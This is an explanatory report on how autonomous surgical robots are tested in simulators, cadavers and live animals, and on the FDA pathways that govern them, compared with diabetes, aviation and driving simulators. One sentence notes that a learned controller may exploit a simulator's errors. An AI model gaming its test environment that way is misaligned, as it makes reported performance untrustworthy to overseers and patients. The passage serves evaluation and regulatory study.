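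This problem had already appeared in the simulator. When Yee and colleagues replaced the perfect information with the video software, full approaches fell from 81% to 25% and violations rose from 19% to 50%. The policy scored 81% with perfect information, and in the operations on live rabbits a surgeon had to supply that information. A licence based on those operations could cover a robot that a surgeon steps through each phase, but not one that decides when to start cutting.

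### Why a simulator can rank designs and still get the rates wrong

The simulator's job was to pick a design, and for that it doesn't need accurate rates. Suppose that it overstates the success of policy A by b_A and of policy B by b_B. Then

real lead of A over B = simulated lead − (b_A − b_B).

Two equal errors cancel out, however large they are. The ranking goes wrong only when the errors differ by more than the lead in simulation.

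Paired trials, in which researchers run the same policies in simulation and in reality, often show this pattern. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five policies on 45 matched layouts of household objects. The simulator ranked all five correctly but overstated their success by 9 to 31 percentage points. Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, studied two-armed robots. Their simulation identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by 31 points on average. The error can also go the other way, as it did for the rabbit simulator's violation rate. *DREAM* (2026) describes a simulator that ranked three policies correctly on two tasks but mostly understated their success by 7 to 14 points.

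Surgical results are less consistent. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* compared six versions of suturing policies in its learned simulator and on a real da Vinci research robot. Simulated success was 14 points too high on average. Training the simulator without examples of failure raised the excess to about 32 points but made the ranking of policies only slightly worse. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a faster successor. The successor's overall correlation with results on the robot was 0.70, but the correlations for handing over a needle and tying a knot were negative, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. A good overall correlation therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions for a particular task. The simulator also sometimes generated a false path for the thread where it crossed itself.

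A simulator fault is especially harmful to rankings when it affects some policies more than others. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that a widely used physics engine sometimes detected a collision that had not happened and threw a correctly placed object out of its container. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, such faults occurred in 40 of one model's 44 failures but in only 6 of another's 10. After the team repaired the engine, the simulated ranking of five models followed their ranking on a real robot.

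Soft objects also need a simulator tuned to them. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that the correlation between simulated and real results for threading a rope was 0.90 with such a simulator, compared with 0.24 with a standard one.

Nobody has tested the rabbit simulator's ranking in this way, because only one design was tried on the real arms, and Oh and colleagues say they claim no rank correlation. The large differences it found between designs are still fairly credible. The winner made full approaches in 81% of episodes, compared with 12% for the same kind of policy with an older image network, and the simulator's errors on the two would have to differ by more than 69 points to reverse their order. The winner's lead over the runner-up is much less secure. It was 31 points, or five episodes out of 16, and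 Hickok's errors differed by up to 22 points between policies even with rigid objects. Picking the best of 31 designs on 16 episodes each also favours one that got lucky.

### What retraining did to the earlier evidence

Before operating on live rabbits, the team retrained the policy from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four other live rabbits. They kept the winning design but swapped the cutter for a dissector and gave the policy control of electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut tissue. The policy tested in the simulator and on the cadaver could not control electrosurgery, so those stages provided no evidence about the new policy's most dangerous action.

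The earlier results are still evidence that the design can learn this kind of task, but they are weak evidence about the new policy, because training the same design twice can produce robots that behave differently. Cowling trained one policy four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four versions started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, although their prediction errors differed by only about 1%. Yee and colleagues changed the data as well.

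The researchers accepted the retrained policy after it passed checks, fixed in advance, on the last 5% of the live recordings. For example, it had to detect every closing of the jaws, and its rate of wrongly firing the current was 0.019, within the limit of 0.05. Checking for specific dangerous events is better than measuring average error. But the checks still used recordings of a surgeon's operations, so they didn't test how the policy handled its own mistakes, the same weakness that had made prediction error misleading. Running the retrained policy on a cadaver again would have tested this, even though dead tissue is a poor test of electrosurgery.

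Yee and colleagues also tried starting the live training from the cadaver policy's weights. This lowered prediction error when they used only a quarter of the live data, but made almost no difference when they used all of it. It also didn't change which checks the policy passed. They conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, but the experiment doesn't show this, because every policy in it had trained on live data. It suggests that little of what the policy learned from cadavers carried over, which is another reason not to count the cadaver results in the new policy's favour.

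### Four rabbits on one day

In the live operations, the policy cut living tissue with electric current, which went further than the Hong Kong team's assistive tasks in a live animal or SRT-H's work on dead organs. In three of the four rabbits, it went from the first approach to the cut in 34, 17 and 15 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

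In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm in an awkward joint position, and the arm's controller aborted before the policy could act on the tissue. The surgeon finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller, which is fair when judging the policy alone, since it completed all three operations it started. But a hospital would be licensing the whole system, which completed three of four. The simulated episodes did not include a surgeon handing over the arms, so they could not have revealed this problem.

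One of the safety results also provides little evidence about the policy's judgement. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed whenever the policy fired the current, but the system blocks the current unless they are closed, so the result shows that the interlock worked.

Three successes are compatible with a wide range of failure rates. A policy that failed one operation in four would still complete three in a row about 42% of the time. The team ran all the operations on one day, so they could not see how results vary from day to day, for instance with a new camera calibration or a different surgeon at the hand-over. A rabbit has only one appendix, so they also could not repeat an operation on the same animal to separate the policy's variability from differences between rabbits, although on the cadaver they could rehearse the cut many times without severing the tissue.

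## What must a surgical robot prove before it acts on patients?

In the United States, a team whose robot has operated on live animals needs the FDA's permission to test it on patients, and further permission to sell it. The amount of evidence the FDA asks for depends mainly on whether a similar device is already on sale, and only loosely on how much the robot does without a surgeon.

### Three routes to market and one to a first trial

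The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III. It treats all surgical robots as class II, or moderate risk, according to Lee and colleagues. They trace this to 1993, when the agency cleared AESOP, a robotic arm that positions the surgeon's camera.

| Route | When a developer uses it | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one, usually on the basis of non-clinical tests |
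| De Novo classification | Nothing similar is on sale, but the risk is low or moderate | Specified controls keep the risk acceptable; clinical tests may be among them |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is high-risk (class III) | The device is safe and effective in its own right, normally on the basis of clinical trials |
| Investigational device exemption (IDE) | The developer wants to study the device in patients before selling it | The expected benefits and knowledge justify the risk to participants |

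For a 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as an older device, which the FDA calls its predicate. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

This approach is sound in principle because phantom tests that overstate the old and new models' performance equally still allow a fair comparison, as with the simulators that ranked designs correctly. The manufacturer can then rely on the predicate's record in patients. The argument weakens as the devices become less alike. A surgeon at the controls can compensate for tissue that behaves unexpectedly, but an autonomous robot may not be able to, so a bench test that was good enough for a hand-controlled predicate could miss the autonomous robot's main weakness.

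In February 2024, the FDA used the De Novo route for Virtual Incision's miniature robot, which a surgeon controls to remove part of the colon. Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024), a copy of the FDA's record, lists clinical testing as a "special control", along with further clinical validation after the robot goes on sale. Special controls also bind later devices of the same type, so a competitor that names this robot as its predicate cannot skip the clinical tests. The robot took the De Novo route because it was new, not because of its level of autonomy.

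Developers have some choice of regulatory pathway. MedTech Dive reported in 2025 that SS Innovations, which makes a soft-tissue robot, had switched its focus from a De Novo application to a 510(k) to reach the US market sooner. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would count as class III and need premarket approval. They think this requirement might increase confidence in such robots but could also shut out smaller companies.

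An IDE is the most relevant route for robots like STAR and SRT-H, which have not yet been used on patients. For a study with significant risk, the developer submits a trial plan and reports all earlier laboratory and animal tests to the FDA, and an ethics board must also approve the study. No rule fixes how many phantoms or pigs are enough. The agency weighs the risk to participants against the likely benefit and the value of the knowledge gained, and a trial can limit that risk by enrolling few patients and keeping a surgeon ready to take over. Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically assisted surgical devices* reports that the FDA also wants studies of robots for cancer to include rules for stopping early and periodic reports to the agency.

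An IDE also covers only the use under study. In 2025, for example, Medtronic began its third American IDE study of its Hugo robot, this one in gynecology. Earlier studies, which included hernia repair, had produced good results, but the company still had to collect evidence for gynecologic surgery.

### What the 49 cleared robots had behind them

Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots in FDA records of clearances from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 44 came to market through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 had accompanying data from clinical tests.

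| Level of autonomy | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 (31%) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| 3 | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| All | 49 | 19 (39%) |

The share rises with autonomy, which is reassuring, but the top two levels contain only seven robots. The counts also don't show how many patients the tests included or whether anyone compared the robot with ordinary surgery. All three level 3 robots used the 510(k) route, whose requirements for clinical data don't depend on autonomy.

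The FDA describes surgical robots in terms that leave little room for autonomy. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that a surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* still describes the devices as a means for surgeons to control and move instruments. Yet the agency first cleared the bone-milling robot TSolution One in 2015 as well.

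Outsiders can't always tell what software the FDA reviewed. Two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, but Lee and colleagues found three more whose makers advertised it on their websites and did not mention it in the FDA summaries. They did not establish why. The makers may have used the term loosely in their marketing, which would not harm patients, or a learned component may have reached the operating room without anyone testing it as a learned component.

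Coste, Barbot and Chevalier (2024), in *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found much the same across Europe and the United States. They examined ten robots that they judged to use AI, though seven of the manufacturers never explicitly said so. Only six of the 30 associated studies took place at more than one hospital. Results from a single hospital may reflect unusually skilled surgeons or easy cases.

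The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The four remote-controlled robots in the sample were all in class IIb, while the six that surgeons guide by hand ranged from class I to IIb. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most surgical robots are exempt. A European hospital may therefore have less public evidence about a robot than an American hospital, even if the manufacturer gave its certifier a full file.

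European rules also fit badly with robots that learn. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that the regulation is written for devices that stay the same after certification, whereas a learning system may drift or get worse without anyone noticing. They propose continuous monitoring, with thresholds at which use stops automatically. In the United States, the surgeons' society SAGES (2025) makes a similar complaint about device classes. The FDA partly addresses the problem with the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes future software changes and how it will test them before making them. Such a plan could cover a retrained suturing policy, provided its tests can detect when the policy has become worse.

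### How small changes add up

Manufacturers often compare a new device with a predicate that itself reached the market by comparison with an older one. Small changes can add up to a large one. Regulatory scholars call this predicate creep, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, define as a cycle of technological change through repeated clearances. For instance, a new model may use a different material or power source, or work on a different part of the body.

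*Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) gives an example from outside surgery. In 1995 the FDA cleared a computerised kit that screens for illegal drugs. Ten years later the kit served as the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disease, and in 2008 that software served as the predicate for a test that identifies where a tumour began. All three products use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but evidence that the first detects drugs is not evidence that the third recognises cancer.

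Small losses in performance can accumulate across clearances even when every comparison is honest. Suppose each round of bench tests cannot detect a drop of one percentage point in the success rate. Ten clearances in a row could then hide a drop of ten points, although each device was judged "equivalent" to the one before. Comparing the tenth device with the first would catch this, but a manufacturer needs only one valid predicate and will usually pick a recent one.

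The chain may also begin with a device that nobody tested well. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) traces such chains for the synthetic sheets that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, all of which reached the American market through 510(k). It reports that in most cases nobody had adequately assessed the predicates for safety and effectiveness. Many patients benefited from meshes, but a significant number suffered irreversible complications, some linked to design and materials.

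Surgical robots change in small steps too. Fifteen of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review first reached the market before 2015 and later obtained further clearances for expanded capabilities. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* cites a more recent example, a March 2026 510(k) for da Vinci instruments that give the surgeon a sense of force. That improvement leaves the surgeon in charge. But a manufacturer could add automatic camera movement in one submission, an automatic stitch in another and a full row of stitches in a third, without ever comparing a robot that sews with one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues worry about this and ask whether a robot without machine learning should serve as the predicate for one that has it.

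### Autonomy that surgeons already use

Several machines already cut or remove human tissue without a person guiding each movement. Gumbs and colleagues cite laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental robots that drill the jaw for an implant.

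| Machine | What people settle beforehand | What the machine then does | Published level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSolution One (hip and knee) | The surgeon approves a plan for the individual patient | Mills the bone | 3; Gumbs and colleagues rate robotic bone milling 4 |
| ARTAS iX (hair) | The surgeon approves a strategy | Tracks and harvests follicles, adjusting for the patient's movement | 3 |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 (prostate biopsy) | The doctor accepts or changes the proposed biopsy plan | Positions the needle guide and the stop that limits depth | 3 |
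| AquaBeam (prostate) | The surgeon makes a treatment map from ultrasound and camera images | Removes tissue with a jet of water | 2 |
| Dental implant robots | The clinician plans the implant | Drill the bone under supervision | 2 |
| Laser eye surgery | The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye | Cuts the flap and reshapes the cornea | 4 |

Three groups of authors each assign a different autonomy level (2, 3 or 4) to machines that cut bone to a plan under supervision. Shahid and colleagues, citing Lee and colleagues' review, state that no level 4 or 5 device is in clinical use. Gumbs and colleagues, however, say that level 4 is routine and that a pacemaker is level 5 "in all but name".

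Gumbs and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues about what the machines do, but the two groups rate them differently. Gumbs and colleagues ask whether the machine or the surgeon's hand alters the tissue, while Lee and colleagues ask who makes the plan. A laser that runs on the surgeon's settings would fall nearer level 2 on the second test because it doesn't choose its own plan. Lee and colleagues also exclude radiation systems because these require no incision, whereas Gumbs and colleagues include them.

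Lee and colleagues' test is more useful for deciding what evidence to require, because choosing where to cut and cutting accurately are different abilities. A developer who cited laser eye surgery as a precedent for "level 4" would have evidence only of accurate cutting.

### Why less evidence was enough

There are good reasons why these robots could need less evidence than a robot like SRT-H, though the FDA's clearance doesn't prove that the evidence for them was adequate.

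Once a surgeon has judged where to cut and approved the plan, testers only need to check whether the robot follows it, which they can do by measuring the distance between the planned and actual cuts. Bone keeps its shape while the robot works, so that measurement means nearly the same thing on a plastic model, in a cadaver and in a patient, and the sim-to-real gap should be small. The weak point is registration, the step that matches the plan to the position of the patient's bone. If registration is off by 3 mm, a robot can follow its plan perfectly and still cut in the wrong place. Registration is also easier on a tidy bench than in an operating room.

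Hair doesn't hold still in the same way, so ARTAS iX has to adjust as the patient moves. But a mistake destroys only one follicle, and each session includes many extractions, so evidence about reliability builds up quickly at little risk. Pacemakers work without the safeguard of a doctor approving each pulse, but their task is extremely narrow. They monitor one organ's rhythm and have few possible responses, so testers can cover most of the situations the device will meet.

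Soft-tissue robots with learned policies have few of these advantages. STAR comes closest, since its operator picks a suture plan before it sews, but the bowel moves, so the plan can go out of date between stitches. SRT-H works out its movements from camera images as it goes. A surgeon could approve the instruction to clip the artery, but the robot would still choose which tube to clip, and in one of its eight tests the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once. Testers would have to check the robot's choices as well as its accuracy, in tissue that bleeds and shifts.

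A developer can recover some of these advantages by giving up autonomy. For example, a surgeon set each phase for the rabbit robot, and an operator approved each firing of STAR's needle in live pigs. This is probably the right trade for a first trial in patients, but the trial would then support a licence only for use with the same level of human control.

### The draft guidance of September 2026

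In late September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a robotically assisted surgical device. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), by Medmarc, an insurer of device companies, says this appears to be the device centre's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after surgical robots appeared in the United States.

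The FDA's draft guidance recommends both clinical and non-clinical testing, the latter on benches, cadavers and animals. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page draft sets out criteria for areas including stability and delay, the motion and position of instruments, the surgeon's view, software, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data and training. Engineers can measure many of these on a bench. If an instrument lags behind the surgeon's hand by a tenth of a second on a physical model of the body, it will probably lag by about as much in a patient. For a remote-controlled robot, such measurements address much of the risk because the surgeon supplies the judgement.

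These criteria cover much less of the risk for an autonomous robot. It needs accurate instruments and secure software, but meeting the criteria would not show that it can tell an artery from a duct. The FDA's draft excludes autonomous systems, along with robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, though the FDA notes that some of the recommendations may still be relevant to them.

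The boundary is also unclear. Medmarc describes the covered systems as teleoperated and under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A bone-milling robot works under supervision, but nobody teleoperates it while it cuts. Manufacturers of level 2 and 3 robots need to know which side of the boundary their robots fall on, since that affects which tests they should plan.

Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. STAR's live tests exposed problems that tests on its phantom had not, which supports keeping animal tests, but a simulator can supply far more cases.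 The final guidance could explain how the FDA's separate rules for judging a computer model's credibility apply to robots. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has listed surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### The workshop on autonomous devices

The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded systems on 2 and 3 December 2026. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to share experience that would help it evaluate benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical considerations and policy for devices still in development. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised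 more than 50 robotic systems and that advances in several fields have sped up the development of autonomous capabilities.

The workshop's discussion of evidence was a consultation about how to weigh benefit against risk. If the agency and the industry have yet to agree on terms, they are not close to setting a pass mark for each test stage, and the dispute over levels 2, 3 and 4 suggests that reaching agreement will take work. Weighing benefit against risk is a sensible place to start, because no fixed number of successful animal operations would suit every procedure, but it means developers can't know in advance how much testing will satisfy the agency. The FDA is also consulting on generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, for these devices, the agency may rely partly on checks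 after sale rather than wholly on evidence before sale.

Some developers will need an answer soon. In August 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. Medmarc notes that the September draft also excludes interventional catheters, so a stroke robot appears to fall outside it on two counts. Its developers will have to work out with the FDA, case by case, what they must show before the robot treats a patient.

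## When has a simulator been accepted in place of a physical test?

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that in 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of the control programs used in artificial pancreases. An artificial pancreas treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, the control program calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. Nobody approves each dose, even though an overdose can kill.

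### A simulated patient with diabetes

*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* divides the simulation into a patient, a sensor, a controller and a pump. The developer supplies the controller. The simulated sensor gives it readings with realistic errors, and the simulated pump delivers insulin under the skin in small steps. The insulin takes time to reach the blood, so a controller that doesn't account for the delay will keep adding insulin before earlier doses have arrived.

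The patient is a set of equations that track glucose. In outline,

dG/dt = M + L − U − K

where G is the amount of glucose in the blood and tissues, M is the rate at which it arrives from a meal, L the rate at which the liver releases it, U the rate at which the body uses it, and K the rate at which the kidneys remove it. Insulin lowers L and raises U. Other equations describe the stomach and gut, which determine M, and the movement of insulin.

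Each virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in these equations. The 2008 version had 300: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that the values come from a joint distribution that covers the variation seen in real people. A joint distribution matters because some traits are correlated. Heavier people, for example, tend to need more insulin, so a program that drew weight and insulin needs separately would produce patients who could not exist.

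Simulating one patient's day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so a developer can run all 300 virtual patients through a day in about ten minutes. Developers can also simulate conditions that would be unethical to impose on a person. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and meals that the patient forgot to announce. Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care*, credit simulation with cutting the time between first design and human testing from years to months.

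### What the FDA's acceptance allowed

After 2008, a developer could ask the FDA for permission to test a controller on people without first testing it on animals. The FDA's acceptance of the simulator did not allow anyone to sell a controller based on simulated results. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in patients, and that the simulator is for testing extreme situations and stability and ruling out poor designs.

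To replace animal tests, the simulator only had to be at least as informative as they were. Tests on a few diabetic dogs or pigs reveal little about how insulin needs differ between a small child and an adult, and the simulator included 100 virtual children. A live pig is a much more informative test of a surgical robot, so a tissue simulator would have to be more informative to replace it.

*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the "dawn phenomenon", a rise in blood glucose in the early morning. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A controller could do well in that simulator and still give the wrong dose before breakfast. The omission was tolerable for a supervised trial, where staff can check a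 participant's glucose and stop the pump, but the simulator would have been a poor basis for letting people sleep at home with the device.

To close the gap, the developers calibrated the 2017 version on human data from a meal test that uses three labelled forms of glucose to separate the sugar in a meal from the sugar the liver releases. An ordinary blood test measures only the total, and a model can match the total while getting both sources wrong. The revised simulator's daily glucose curves closely followed those from patients' own glucose monitors. Visentin and colleagues had reported in 2014 that the simulator's glucose traces matched those from a clinical trial.

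These comparisons are good evidence that the virtual patients behave like real ones under the conditions studied, but weaker evidence about a new controller, which may push glucose into ranges that few of the recorded patients reached. A match across a group also does not mean that the simulator can predict how one patient will respond.

Researchers sometimes rely on the 2008 acceptance for work that differs from what the FDA reviewed. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* uses a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation in insulin sensitivity, and acknowledges that this limits what its simulations of several meals can show. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a reinforcement-learning controller on 20 virtual patients in an open-source copy of the simulator, and cites the FDA's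 approval of the original as a reason for confidence. That approval does not show that the copy is accurate. It also dates from before learned controllers were common, and a controller trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

### How the FDA judges a model

The acceptance of the diabetes simulator applied only to that model, but FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) gives developers a general method for assessing models. It builds on V&V 40, a verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

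The developer first states the question of interest, which is the decision to be made about the device, and then the context of use, which covers what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. The model's risk combines model influence (how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with the other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). A riskier use needs stronger proof that the model is credible.

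That proof has three main parts. Verification checks that the software solves its equations without bugs or large rounding errors. Validation compares the model's results with measurements from the real system. Uncertainty analysis varies the uncertain inputs and records how much the results change. The developer also has to explain why the validation applies to the context of use, since a model that is accurate for a slow lift may be wrong for a fast one.

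The same simulator, such as the one from the rabbit appendectomy project, can therefore be good enough for one purpose and unacceptable for another.

| | Choosing a design to try on a cadaver | Replacing live animals before a first patient |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which of 31 designs should go on the real arms? | Is this policy safe enough to try on a patient, with a surgeon ready to take over? |
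| Model influence | High, since the simulator makes the choice | High, since no other stage has living tissue |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | A wasted session | A torn organ or a bleed |
| What the model must get right | The order of the designs | How often, and how badly, the policy injures tissue |

For the first use, the team's evidence was arguably enough, since a bad choice would have had minor consequences. For the second, the simulator would fail at each step. The team found and fixed the verification failure, a software fault that snapped the tissue back to its resting position. Validation is a bigger problem. When the team reproduced a surgeon's real lifts, the simulated appendix ended up 11.8 mm from its true position, about twice the error from assuming that the tissue moved with the instrument. The simulated grasp also cannot slip or tear anything, so the team cannot use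 the simulator to estimate how often the policy tears tissue, however many episodes it runs.

The organs' stiffness values came from the literature and are uncertain, so a developer would need to repeat the simulations with the softest and stiffest plausible tissue. If injuries occurred in 1% of runs with soft tissue and 15% with stiff tissue, the FDA ought to judge the robot on a figure near 15%, at least until someone measured the stiffness in patients. A diseased organ's stiffness may fall outside the range for healthy organs.

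The developer would also need measurements from living tissue, so replacing animal tests with a simulator would still require operating on some animals. That could be worthwhile if developers of many later robots used the same simulator, as developers of insulin controllers have done.

The FDA's guidance covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. Learned simulators such as *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* therefore appear to fall outside the guidance. Validation still makes sense for these simulators, but verification is harder because there are no written equations of tissue behavior for the software to solve correctly.

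### Flight simulators

Aviation regulators accept simulators for much of the training pilots would otherwise do in the air. In the United States, regulators grade full flight simulators from level A to level D under Part 60 of the federal rules. To qualify a simulator, its operator runs set manoeuvres, such as a take-off or a climb with one engine out, and shows that quantities such as airspeed and pitch match recordings from test flights of the real aircraft within stated tolerances. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge how it handles. The operator repeats the tests regularly because parts wear out and software changes. In a level D simulator, an experienced pilot can complete the training for a new type of aircraft without flying it. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then carry passengers, with a training captain in the cockpit.

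This is the strongest form of acceptance among these cases, and it depends on how well engineers have measured the aircraft. Aircraft of the same model are nearly identical, so one set of test flights can support simulators all over the world. Livers vary more from person to person, so measurements of one person's liver would not be enough to simulate other people's.

Even here, regulators accept simulators only for manoeuvres that somebody has measured. For years, the US standards concentrated on the approach to a stall, in which a wing begins to lose lift, and did not require simulators to reproduce a full stall accurately. Pilots could therefore practise recovering in a simulator that did not behave like the aircraft. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration added requirements for simulators that airlines use to teach full stalls.

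Flight simulators are also used to qualify people. A pilot has usually flown other aircraft and can cope with some differences between the simulator and the real aircraft. A surgical policy trained on one simulator may have no such experience to draw on, so a simulator that is realistic enough for training pilots might not be realistic enough for licensing a robot.

### Automated driving

Regulators of driverless vehicles have been more cautious, and their rules use simulation alongside physical tests. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules combine five kinds of evidence:

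- simulation, which can cover many dangerous situations
- tests of the real vehicle on a closed track
- tests on public roads
- an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use

The manufacturer combines this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also define the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, such as road types, weather and speed limits. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check that "the combined coverage" of simulation, track and road tests is enough to support the safety case. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement, but the principle is sensible. A manufacturer can run thousands of simulations of a child running out from behind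 a bus, then use a track test with a dummy to check that the real brakes and sensors behave as they did in the simulator.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the rules require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no quantitative performance requirements. A number would be easier to enforce, though a single one could hardly suit both a slow campus shuttle and a lorry on a motorway. Without a number, two authorities may reach different decisions on the same evidence. The forum's members have been writing a guidance document to make these decisions more consistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

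The 2022 text of the European Union's regulation, on EUR-Lex, is more specific. It allows simulation as part of the basis for approval but never the whole, and the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. In another, the vehicle has to keep its lane for at least five minutes while other vehicles swerve or drive close beside it. The manufacturer must also justify how large a difference between simulated and real results is acceptable, and keep every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval. The credibility assessment defines the range of conditions in which the simulator's results are accepted. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the regulation.

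Some physical tests are worth keeping however accurate the simulator becomes. The University of York's guidance on automated driving points out that simulation can show how a system reacts to known triggers of dangerous behaviour, but is less suited to showing that it can handle unknown ones. An engineer has to put a hazard, or at least the conditions that produce it, into a simulator, whereas a public road may present one that nobody thought of. Road tests are less suited to testing known hazards, because a safe test drive will include few emergencies.

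The UN rules were not yet in use by early December 2026. The forum adopted matching rules under two treaties. One is a 1958 agreement under which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of that version on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. The other treaty is a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the forum established that version on the day of the vote, but it has no force in a country until that country adopts it. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards that build on it.

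Regulators are also considering wider use of simulation in other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants favoured using the automated-driving text as a starting point, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). They had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainty, what safety margins to require or what levels of credibility to set.

### Conditions for accepting a simulator

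In all three fields, regulators accepted simulation for a limited purpose, and supervision or physical tests still came before unsupervised use. The diabetes simulator led to human trials. A newly trained pilot flies with a training captain, and a driverless vehicle has to pass track and road tests. Developers of surgical robots and AI agents could meet this condition now by using simulated results only to apply for a supervised trial.

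The simulators could also be matched to measurements from the target environment. Researchers have glucose records from many patients, aircraft makers record test flights, and car companies collect data on public roads. Surgeons' recordings could provide similar data on how tissue visibly moves. But few would include a serious injury, so the data would be poorest on the events that matter most for safety. Tissue also varies with age, disease and earlier surgery, and nothing like the 300 virtual patients exists for the mechanical properties of a diseased gallbladder.

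Another shared condition is that the builders knew which quantities the simulator had to get right. For an insulin controller, most of these concern glucose and insulin, and the controller's one main action is changing the dose. A flight simulator needs many more, but engineers know what they are. The quantities are harder to identify in driving because other road users react, which may be one reason its regulators insist on physical tests. In soft-tissue surgery, the robot's actions change the shape of the tissue, and a cut can't be undone to try another from the same state.

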